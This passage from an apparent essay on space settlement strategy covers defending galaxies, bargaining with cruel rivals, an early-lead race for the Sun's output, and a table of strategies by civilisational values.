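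Humanity is far from secure, because nearly everything we have is on one planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is unlikely, since any hostile neighbour has had a billion years to notice life on Earth. Habitats on changing orbits around the Sun would remove much of this weakness without requiring any more stars.

### Keeping resources from those who would misuse them

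A civilisation might want to keep galaxies from a cruel rival even if it had no use for them itself. Uniform space makes this difficult, because the rival can easily go elsewhere. Protecting one galaxy prevents harm only if the rival then ends up with fewer galaxies in total.

If galaxies are easy to defend, the civilisation could hold many of them for this purpose with fewer resources. It could leave a small guard in each and keep the matter for later. But it would have to arrive first, since taking a galaxy from an established rival would require a lot of resources.

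Bargaining may prevent more harm with fewer resources. Wiblin suggests that a civilisation that objected to what its neighbour was doing could probably get it to stop through negotiation or trade. A rival that wanted only more matter, and was cruel only because it was convenient, might agree to treat its inhabitants well in return for a few extra galaxies. But others might then threaten cruelty to get the same deal.

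People also tend to be too confident that their own side would use the resources better. Wiblin points out that human control of the galaxy would be good only if we used it better than whoever might have settled it instead. A civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it would do better has a reason to improve its values and institutions before it tries to take everything.

### An early lead in the Solar System

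The race for distant galaxies could depend on a much smaller race for the Sun's energy. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives from it, so a group could go from using all the Earth's sunlight to using all the Sun's output in about 31 doublings. Suppose two groups build collectors that double in number every year. If one group starts a year before the other, it will have two-thirds of the sunlight when they run out of room, and if it starts ten years before, it will have 99.9%.

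Rival groups inside the Solar System could attack each other without long delays, so distance wouldn't protect the weaker one. The leader could stop it from building more collectors or launching probes. An early lead is therefore more dangerous here than an equal lead over a group in another galaxy.

A lead in resources might not decide the whole outcome if the weaker group could still launch probes. By Sandberg's figures, a thousandth of the Solar System's mass, converted perfectly into energy and probes, could send more than five tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 0.96c. The leader would have to prevent those launches or send faster probes of its own. If both groups had the same maximum speed, the weaker one could win some galaxies by luck.

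The best time to agree on a division is therefore before anyone has a clear lead, because groups that don't know who will be ahead all have a reason to insure themselves against losing everything. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists the governance of space both as a way to keep humanity's options open and as a way to steer its long-term path. Temporary limits on claims could help keep options open, because waiting a few decades would lose almost none of the reachable universe, while an early monopoly might be impossible to undo.

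### Choosing what to do

The table shows what seems sensible for civilisations with different values, assuming they can trust their probes to keep the aims they start with. "Easy defence" means that holding a galaxy requires far fewer resources than taking it.

| What the civilisation values | No rivals | Rivals and easy defence | Rivals and hard defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of everything, without limit | Settle everything within reach, after taking time to improve the probes | Agree on a division before launch, or race for unclaimed galaxies if that fails | Agree on borders and limits on weapons, and expect to spend heavily on defence |
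| Goals that a few galaxies nearly satisfy | Settle a few galaxies as insurance | Accept even a small share and guard it well | Seek an agreement early, and expand if a larger rival would otherwise be a threat |
| Only what happens at home | Stop when another galaxy no longer repays the effort, and never go beyond the one-signal distance | Fortify home and take only nearby galaxies that are useful to it | Hold a wider buffer, but only where an attacker could still reach home |
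| Preventing cruelty | Leave galaxies empty unless the settlers are very unlikely to cause harm | Reach threatened galaxies first, or pay the rival to behave better | Bargain or restrain the rival early, because a guard may not hold |
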